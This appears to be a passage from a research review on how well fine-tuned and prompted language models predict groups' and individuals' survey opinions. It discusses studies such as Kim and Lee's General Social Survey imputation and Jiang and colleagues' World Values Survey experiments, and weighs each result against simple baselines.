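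*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) used different topics for training and testing. It fine-tuned one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer southern ones, then asked both for numerical answers on nine political subjects, including gay marriage and the Republican Party. If the models had linked the teams to regions and the regions to politics, their answers should have diverged. Instead, the two models ended up with similar distributions of answers, though both had moved away from the original model, which had put more than 95% of its probability on one number for eight of the nine questions.

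The training therefore mostly spread out the answers, much as survey training does. The southern model once wrote that it gave a low number because it did not support gay marriage, but one remark is weak evidence when the overall distributions barely differ. Team preferences are also only weakly related to political views, so we can infer little from the result about training on thousands of survey questions.

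### Reversed wording and related questions

Reversing a statement should reverse its loading. If 80% of group A agree that gun laws should be stricter, about 20% should agree that they should be looser, leaving aside people who want no change. In practice, some respondents agree with almost anything, a tendency called acquiescence. If acquiescence adds four percentage points to each statement, group A's answers become 84% and 24%, and those of a group B that started at 30% and 70% become 34% and 74%. Both pairs add up to 108%. A model that copied the answer from the similar statement would forecast 84% twice for group A, a total of 168%.

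The target is therefore the total that real respondents produce, which may be above 100. Survey researchers measure acquiescence with a balanced index, which uses statements worded in opposite directions so that the content cancels out. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) applies this index to decision models, whose only output is a list of probabilities, but doesn't test models tuned on particular groups. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) compared models' consistency with that of people. In one part of its human study, 81 people each answered several paraphrases of the same questions, and in another, 84 people each answered related questions on one topic. This design would suit a survey-tuned model, but the study didn't include one. Cao and colleagues' shuffling of the answer options is no substitute because it doesn't change the question's meaning.

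Logical consistency is a less straightforward standard. Suppose that 70% of a group want more welfare spending and 65% want lower taxes. At least 35% must want both, and people can hold both views even if a budget may not be able to satisfy them. Converse's welfare supporters held roughly this combination, and a model that made their answers consistent would predict them less accurately. Answering questions can also change how consistent people are. In an experiment that Converse describes, the psychologist McGuire scattered logically related statements through a questionnaire for students. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers were more consistent, although nobody had pointed out the connections.

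Some constraints do apply to percentages. Support for legal abortion in all circumstances should not exceed support for legal abortion after rape, apart from sampling error and careless answers. If 50% of men and 60% of women agree with something, the figure for men and women together must lie between the two. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour propose a check of the second kind for simulated opinions in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* Passing it would show that a model's forecasts are compatible with one another, but a model could pass without having learned anything about what men or women believe. No study of models fine-tuned on group survey answers appears to have reported either check.

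Converse's dynamic constraint suggests a harder test. Researchers could tell the model in the prompt that a group has changed its mind on one issue, and record which of its other forecasts change. They would need to compare these changes with a survey that followed the same people while their views on that issue actually changed. Given Coppock and Green's result, a model that revised all its related forecasts might be more coherent than the people it was supposed to predict. This test, too, seems not to have been run on a survey-tuned model.

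### Knowledge the model already had

Fine-tuning may also teach a model very little about groups and mainly bring out what it learned in pretraining. Zhang, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues conclude in *Extrapolating to Unknown Opinions Using LLMs* (2025) that language models have already learned from their training data which opinions go together. With very little additional data, the similarity between the models' extrapolated opinions and people's own improved by more than 50%.

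The most direct evidence comes from *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (Jahanparast, Hong and Chang, ICLR 2026). The researchers trained probes, which are small models that predict a group's response distribution from a language model's internal activations. Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged. Across 22 American groups, the probes matched the human answers 52 to 66% better than the language model's own output did. The researchers describe the probes as competitive with fine-tuning while using nearly 300 times less computation.

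More detail is available from Papernotes' *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, a machine-written summary, so the specifics are less certain. It lists three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and gives the 66% and 52% as Llama's results on questions with two and three options. The error measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence. The probe gives option k the probability

qₖ = exp(wₖ · x) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · x)

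where x is the list of 4,096 numbers that the language model computes at a given layer and each w is a list of weights that the probe learns. For two options, that makes 8,192 weights. The team used 70% of the questions for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. The probe achieved at least 85% of the gain from LoRA fine-tuning.

According to the abstract, the information emerges rapidly in the middle layers, and the shortfall in the model's answers arises in its last step, the unembedding. This step multiplies the final x by a list of weights for each possible next token. Papernotes reports that retraining only the unembedding achieved 75 to 78% of the gain from LoRA.

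Retraining the unembedding's weights for the letters A and B is almost the same experiment as training a probe on the last layer, so it adds little separate confirmation. When researchers read a forecast from the probabilities of those letters, the unembedding calculates it with the formula above, using its own weights in place of the probe's. The result does show that most of the benefit of fine-tuning is possible without changing how the model processes the group or the question. The other quarter or so may come partly from something new that LoRA taught the model.

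It is less clear that the probe's forecasts drew on knowledge the model already had. The probe learns from real response distributions, so it could learn, for example, which kinds of statement are generally popular and recognise them from x. Training the same probe on a simple text encoder would show how much of the gain comes from the wording of the question. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) describes empirical and conceptual obstacles to reading a model's beliefs from its internal states, and similar doubts apply to reading a group's opinions from them.

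Robbani's results suggest that the knowledge is mostly about questions, because the study's probes improved the forecasts without ranking the groups any better. Correcting overconfidence doesn't explain the improvement, since adjusting the temperature hardly lowered the model's error for groups defined by age and party. Robbani also points out that Jahanparast and colleagues scored each group's forecast only against that group's answers. A probe could therefore achieve the full 52 to 66% while giving all 22 groups nearly the same forecast.

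They did find internal features that respond to particular groups, and changing these features moved the model's answers. In the Papernotes figures, replacing the features for people without a high school diploma with those for college graduates closed 94% of the gap between the model's forecasts for the two groups. Replacing the features for Protestants with those for atheists closed 63% of the gap, and the reverse closed 37%. These percentages measure how close the answers came to the model's own forecast for the other group, so the experiment shows that the features control which group the model answers for, but not whether those answers are right. The team had to leave out some ideological groups because their features were not selective enough, which is unfortunate because ideology is the closest of these traits to a framework.

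Robbani proposes that fine-tuning may re-teach what a model already encodes, but tied to one survey's format, and that this could explain why SubPOP's models transfer poorly to other surveys. It is doubtful that they do transfer poorly, given how well they did on the General Social Survey. We would expect transfer to a new survey if training had improved access to general knowledge from pretraining. Such transfer would not show whether that knowledge consists of separate associations or a framework, because pretraining could have supplied either.

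### Is a framework more than compact correlations?

One answer is that if a few numbers per group predict each group's answers to hundreds of new questions, that is all it means for the group to have a framework and for the model to have learned it. Converse gives this view some support. He calls economy and constraint "companion concepts" because the more constrained a system is, the more briefly one can describe it. The view also resembles interpretationism in the philosophy of mind, which holds that having certain beliefs means behaving in ways that are best explained and predicted by attributing those beliefs.

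Its defenders can add that people would fail a stricter test. Few of the Americans in Converse's interviews judged politics by an abstract principle. If a framework has to consist of reasons its holders could give, then most groups in OpinionQA don't have one, and we can't fault a model for failing to learn it.

The opposing view is that a framework must supply reasons and settle new cases. Converse distinguished knowing which beliefs go together from knowing why they do. He expected most Americans to know that communists were atheists, but only as a bare fact, like oranges being orange, and he doubted that more than a quarter would try to explain it. He argued that someone who understands the reasons can work out how a true believer would respond in a new situation. Correlations can also change over time. By the 1960s, the anti-alcohol temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town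 Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left, so a forecaster who knew only the later alignment would have got the earlier one wrong.

The temperance example is also a problem for this side of the argument. Activists had argued equally well from temperance doctrine for the earlier alliance, so the doctrine gave them reasons but didn't determine which side to join. Similarly, the Shakers and the Amish withdrew from the world, but that didn't determine what they should think of machines. People's reasons may determine their positions on new cases less than they believe.

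Zhang and colleagues report that language models can write out reasoning for their extrapolations. But a written explanation doesn't establish that the extrapolation depended on that reasoning.

An experiment could check for that dependence. Suppose a group opposes a genetically modified crop, and most members say this is because large companies would control the seed. Researchers could survey the group and prompt the model about an identical crop that a public university gives away. If the model's forecast depends on that reason, the opposition it predicts should fall by about as much as the members' opposition does. A model that had learned only that this group dislikes genetically modified food would predict the same opposition to both crops.

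One side would describe a success as further accurate prediction, and the other as evidence that the model follows the group's reasons. The difference hardly matters to a pollster, but it matters more to someone who wants to use a model to speak for a group on a question its members have never discussed. There would be no survey answers to check the forecast against, so people could examine only the reasons.

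## Do fine-tuned models predict what individual people think about questions they were not asked?

A group's percentages don't show which answers go together in one person. For example, two towns of ten people could have the same percentages in favour of higher welfare spending and of lower immigration, but different numbers of people who favour both.

| Number of people who favour | Town 1 | Town 2 |
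|---|---|---|
| Both policies | 4 | 1 |
| Only higher welfare spending | 1 | 4 |
| Only lower immigration | 1 | 4 |
| Neither policy | 4 | 1 |

Half of the residents of each town favour each policy, so a forecast of 50% for each policy is exactly right in both towns. The correlation between the two answers is 0.6 in Town 1 and −0.6 in Town 2, so a resident who favours higher welfare spending has an 80% chance of also favouring lower immigration in Town 1 and a 20% chance in Town 2. A forecaster who knows only the percentages can't predict a resident's answers better than a coin toss would.

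Comparing groups doesn't show the link either. Suppose that in a third town, four people favour both policies, three favour only welfare spending and three favour only lower immigration. Support for each policy is 70% there and 50% in Town 2, so the town with more support for one policy also has more support for the other. Yet within each town, people who favour one policy are less likely to favour the other. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how individuals' answers are linked from how group averages are linked. The factor model of group answers describes only the group-level links.

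Tests on individuals are therefore more demanding, but their results mean little unless they are compared with the score from always choosing each question's most popular answer. The same is true of Zhao and colleagues' test of GPO on individuals.

### Missing answers, years and questions

The largest test on individuals is Kim and Lee's *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023). It used General Social Survey data from 1972 to 2021, with 68,846 respondents and 3,699 questions, and reduced every answer to one of two options, such as agree or disagree. About two thirds of the questions are about attitudes, and most of the rest are about behaviour.

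Like GPO, their method uses an unchanged language model (Alpaca-7B) only to turn each question into numbers. A small network combines three lists of 50 numbers, one each for the question, the respondent and the survey year. The respondent's numbers start at random, and training adjusts them to fit that person's known answers, so people who answer alike end up with similar numbers. The first layers of the network compute

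xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ

Here x₀ is the three lists joined, xₗ is the result after l layers, Wₗ and bₗ are trained weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Because of the multiplication, the same trait can make a person more likely to agree with one statement and less likely to agree with another. The network outputs the probability that the person gives the positive answer. To forecast public opinion, Kim and Lee average these probabilities using survey weights and apply a correction.

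They tested the method on three tasks. In each task, they hid about a tenth of the data at a time until they had hidden everything once. In the first, they hid single answers. In the second, they hid everyone's answers to a question in a given year but kept the answers from other years. In the third, they hid all answers to a question, as if the survey had never asked it.

| Hidden data | AUC for individuals | Correlation for public opinion | Forecasts within 5 points |
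|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 0.868 | above 0.98 | 91.9% |
| A question in one year | 0.862 | above 0.98 | 73.6% |
| A question in every year | 0.701 | 0.68 | 17.5% |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

The method is good at filling in results for years when a question was not asked. For 624 combinations of question and year that the General Social Survey had not covered, the model's forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.79 with other pollsters' results. This is close to the correlation of 0.82 between the General Social Survey and other pollsters when they asked the same question in the same year. The model could do this because it had people's answers to the same question from other years.

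Accuracy fell sharply when no such answers existed. Only about a third of the forecasts of public opinion on never-asked questions were within ten percentage points of the real figure. Kim and Lee call this performance modest and advise caution about replacing surveys with language models.

Even the AUC of 0.701 on never-asked questions may depend little on who the respondent is. In the missing-year task, Kim and Lee shuffled the respondents' numbers, which is the equivalent of a swapped-group control for individuals. The AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.720, so more than 60% of the model's advantage over guessing remained when it had the wrong person. This is possible because the measure compares answers to different questions, and a model can rank them fairly well using only the popularity of each statement. The 0.720 is higher than the 0.701 the model scored on never-asked questions with the right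 person. Kim and Lee don't report the same control for never-asked questions, so we don't know how much of the 0.701 depends on the person.

Kim and Lee chose the never-asked questions at random, so some could closely resemble questions in the training data. For example, the General Social Survey has two versions of its question on same-sex marriage, which differ mainly in the word "should". If one version was in the hidden tenth, the other was probably in the training data.

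Kim and Lee checked whether the model relied on closely related questions. They removed whole sets of questions on a theme and, separately, up to 50 of the questions most strongly correlated with the one they were testing. Accuracy fell only slightly, which they interpret as evidence that the model uses broad patterns of belief. But they ran these checks on missing years, where the model could still learn from answers to the same question in other years, so the results don't show how accurate it would be on a new question without the related ones.

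There is better evidence that the way the language model represents the questions helps prediction. On never-asked questions, the AUC was 0.573 with RoBERTa-large, 0.661 with GPT-J-6B and 0.701 with Alpaca-7B. The numbers that represent respondents and years don't pass through the language model, so these differences must come from how each model represents the questions. All three models are old, and a newer one might do better.

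However, training on decades of survey answers gave no clear advantage over prompting. On the 2018 survey, the trained model correctly predicted 67.2% of the answers to never-asked questions, while GPT-4o without fine-tuning predicted 70.3%. But GPT-4o's prompt included the person's answers to the ten questions most correlated with the target question. A pollster couldn't pick those ten for a new question, because doing so requires knowing how people answered it.

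### New people but familiar questions

Kim and Lee's method has to train on some of a person's answers before it can predict the others. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested models on people who were not in the training data. They turned the answers to 253 World Values Survey questions into first-person statements. For each of 800 people, a model received 200 of the person's statements and had to choose the person's answers to 39 other questions.

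The team first gave ten untuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two hundred of a person's answers and had them predict others. When the options recorded only which side a person took, the models chose correctly 56 to 65% of the time. Always choosing the most popular answer among the training respondents worldwide, which ignores individual differences, was right 65.0% of the time, slightly more often than the best of the ten models. Newer models might make better use of a person's answers.

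The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples that paired some of a person's statements with that person's answer to another question. They compared the fine-tuned model with a method that finds the training respondents who share the most answers with the test person and predicts the most common answer among them. The table averages results for answers that record only which side a person takes and answers that also record how strongly the person feels.

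| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untuned Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2% |
| Most popular answer worldwide | 56.8% |
| Most similar people among 1,600 | 62.4% |
| Most similar people in the whole training set | 66.6% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 67.7% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 21.5 percentage points, a relative improvement of 46.6%. About half of that gain only brought the model up to the accuracy of always guessing the most popular answer. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of more than 50% for extrapolated opinions, but this is also a relative figure, so it is hard to interpret without the score of a simple baseline.

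The other half of the gain in Jiang and colleagues' study requires information about the person. Some of it may come from recognising where the person lives, since a country's most popular answer is usually a better guess than the world's. The team's models trained on people from a single continent usually did best or second best on that continent.

The method based on similar people only counts matching answers, yet it was just 1.1 points less accurate than the language model, so the gain doesn't require much understanding of the questions. The counting method needed data from about 92,000 people, while the language model used 1,600 examples per question. With 1,600 people, the counting method scored only 62.4%, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that the language model learns more from each example. But they drew a new sample for each of the 253 questions, so the language model probably saw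 answers from far more than 1,600 people in total.

Training covered all 253 questions, including the ones in the test, so the model had seen how other people answered every test question. Like GPO's original results, these results show that a method can work out which respondents from its training data a new person resembles.

The gains seem to have depended closely on the answer options used in training. A model trained only on which side people took got 44.1% right when it also had to predict how strongly they felt, while one trained on the detailed answers got 59.9%. Choosing the most popular detailed answer was right 48.7% of the time. This isn't a fair test of new questions, because the first model's training included nothing about how strongly people felt. But the model did worse than choosing the most popular answer even though its training had covered the subject of every question.

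### Untuned models and a Taiwanese election survey

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompting without fine-tuning, which gives a baseline for judging what fine-tuning adds. Despite the title, all the answers come from one survey, of 1,206 people, that followed Taiwan's elections in January 2024. Each prompt gave a model five demographic facts about a respondent and the respondent's answers to 28 questions, and asked it to predict the answers to 14 others. The prompt also included the share of the population that chose each answer.

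| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most popular answer | 46.6% |
| Statistical model using demographics only | 47.0% |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest using demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% |

A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. This one learned from about 960 other people's answers to the same questions, so the questions were new to the language models but not to the forest. Ku and colleagues emphasise that the best language model came within about six percentage points of the forest, or roughly 90% of its accuracy. But always guessing the most popular answer achieves 80% of the forest's accuracy without any information about the person. Qwen's improvement over that baseline was a little less than half of the forest's.

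The 14 questions were also less new than the study suggests. The team made sure each had at least one related question among the 28, such as another question on trust in institutions. This makes sense for testing whether models can use links between opinions, but predicting answers to related questions is much easier than predicting views on a subject the known answers don't cover.

Accuracy varied widely by subject. On average, the language models were right 67.2% of the time about which party a person thought would best improve welfare, slightly more often than the forest. They were right only 23.3% of the time about where a person stood between independence for Taiwan and unification with China. Ku and colleagues use Converse's idea of constraint to explain the variation, arguing that opinions tied to party loyalty should be easier to predict.

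The number of answer options probably explains part of the range in accuracy. The three subjects with the lowest accuracy are the only ones with an 11-point scale, on which an exact match is hard. One of them is how much people liked the governing party. The models got only 29.5% of those answers right, even though the subject is highly partisan.

The scale can't fully explain the models' failure on independence, because the forest predicted 56.1% of answers to the same question correctly. Two of the three models' predictions were more spread out than people's real answers, with standard deviations 12% and 24% too large. These models may have inferred too extreme a position from a person's party or national identity, whereas the forest could learn which positions similar people took. Caution caused by safety training is a less convincing explanation, because removing the models' tendency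 to refuse requests raised Gemma's accuracy on this question from 12.0% to 18.5% but lowered gpt-oss's from 28.2% to 18.6%.

Ku and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models. Fine-tuning a language model on other people's answers to these 14 questions might give it the forest's advantage, but then the questions would no longer be new. The more relevant experiment would be to fine-tune on answers to the 28 known questions and test on the other 14.

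People don't always give the same answer twice, so no method could reach 100% accuracy in any of these studies. Ku and colleagues cite an earlier study by Park and colleagues that gave language models the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person. The models predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. Interviews seem to contain much more information about a person than a demographic profile does, but they cost far more than a few survey questions.

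### Recognising the person behind the description

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found that a model can predict individuals better after training on their demographics without learning how groups differ. They used 147,297 ratings in which 2,614 annotators in the United States judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from four kinds of input: the text alone; the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education; the text with an ID number for the annotator; or all of these together.

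The first test used new texts rated by annotators who were in the training data. Adding the annotators' demographics to the text improved the predictions on all five tasks, but adding their ID numbers improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the ID number alone. The second test used new annotators, though the texts could have appeared in the training data. ID numbers can't help predict the ratings of annotators the model hasn't seen, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups differ. They improved the predictions only negligibly over the text alone.

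The researchers suspected that the model had used demographic descriptions to identify individual annotators. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, the model can link that description to her personal habits without learning anything about Hispanic people or women. To test this, they compared annotators whose combination of traits was unique in the test data with those who had the most common combinations. Demographics helped most with the unique annotators and gave no consistent or substantial gain for people with common combinations. The study doesn't give a single percentage for how much of the improvement came from recognising individuals, but the two tests together suggest that most of it did.

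Jiang and colleagues' results also suggest that group membership reveals fairly little about a person. A model trained on demographic descriptions predicted which side people took 67.4% of the time, 2.5 points better than always guessing the most popular answer worldwide. A model trained on people's other answers was right 73.5% of the time. Kim and Lee also found that adding demographics made little difference to their model, though they kept party and ideology in the model.

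A model could have learned a real difference between groups and still predict individuals poorly, so these findings don't show that group forecasts are useless. Suppose that 55% of women and 45% of men find a text offensive. Knowing someone's gender raises the accuracy of the best guess only from 50% to 55%, an improvement that could easily disappear in noisy ratings. But the ten-point gap is large for a forecast of each group's percentage. Judging the tone of a text is also a different task from answering a question about politics or religion.

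If the same people appear in training and testing, a model may be able to identify them from a detailed profile, which matters for any study that trains on individual respondents and then claims to have learned about groups. Suh and colleagues avoid this problem by training on pooled answers. But a group's name can also work like an ID number, because the model can use it to select which training answers to imitate. Suh and colleagues tested their model on unseen age groups, which is similar to Orlikowski and colleagues' test on new annotators, but they did not compare it with a model trained on the questions alone. In Orlikowski and colleagues' study, that comparison showed that the demographic descriptions had added almost nothing for new people.

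A model can also predict group averages fairly well and still almost completely fail to predict individuals. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, prompted two open models to answer 42 European Social Survey questions as respondents from 30 countries. The models' country averages were moderately accurate, but the models had almost no ability to predict individuals' answers. Wang attributes this to the country label, which the models used to make assumptions about everyone who lived there. A regional average calculated from survey data came closer to the real country figures than the models' averages did.

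Fine-tuning on group percentages can't fully correct this, because the percentages leave out most of the links between one person's answers. SubPOP's training data show how conservatives answered each question, so a model can learn how ideology relates to each answer. But the data don't show whether the conservatives who favour higher welfare spending are the same ones who favour lower immigration. Towns 1 and 2 would provide identical training examples, so a model trained on them that predicted the right link for each town would have to get it from pretraining or from other information in the prompt.
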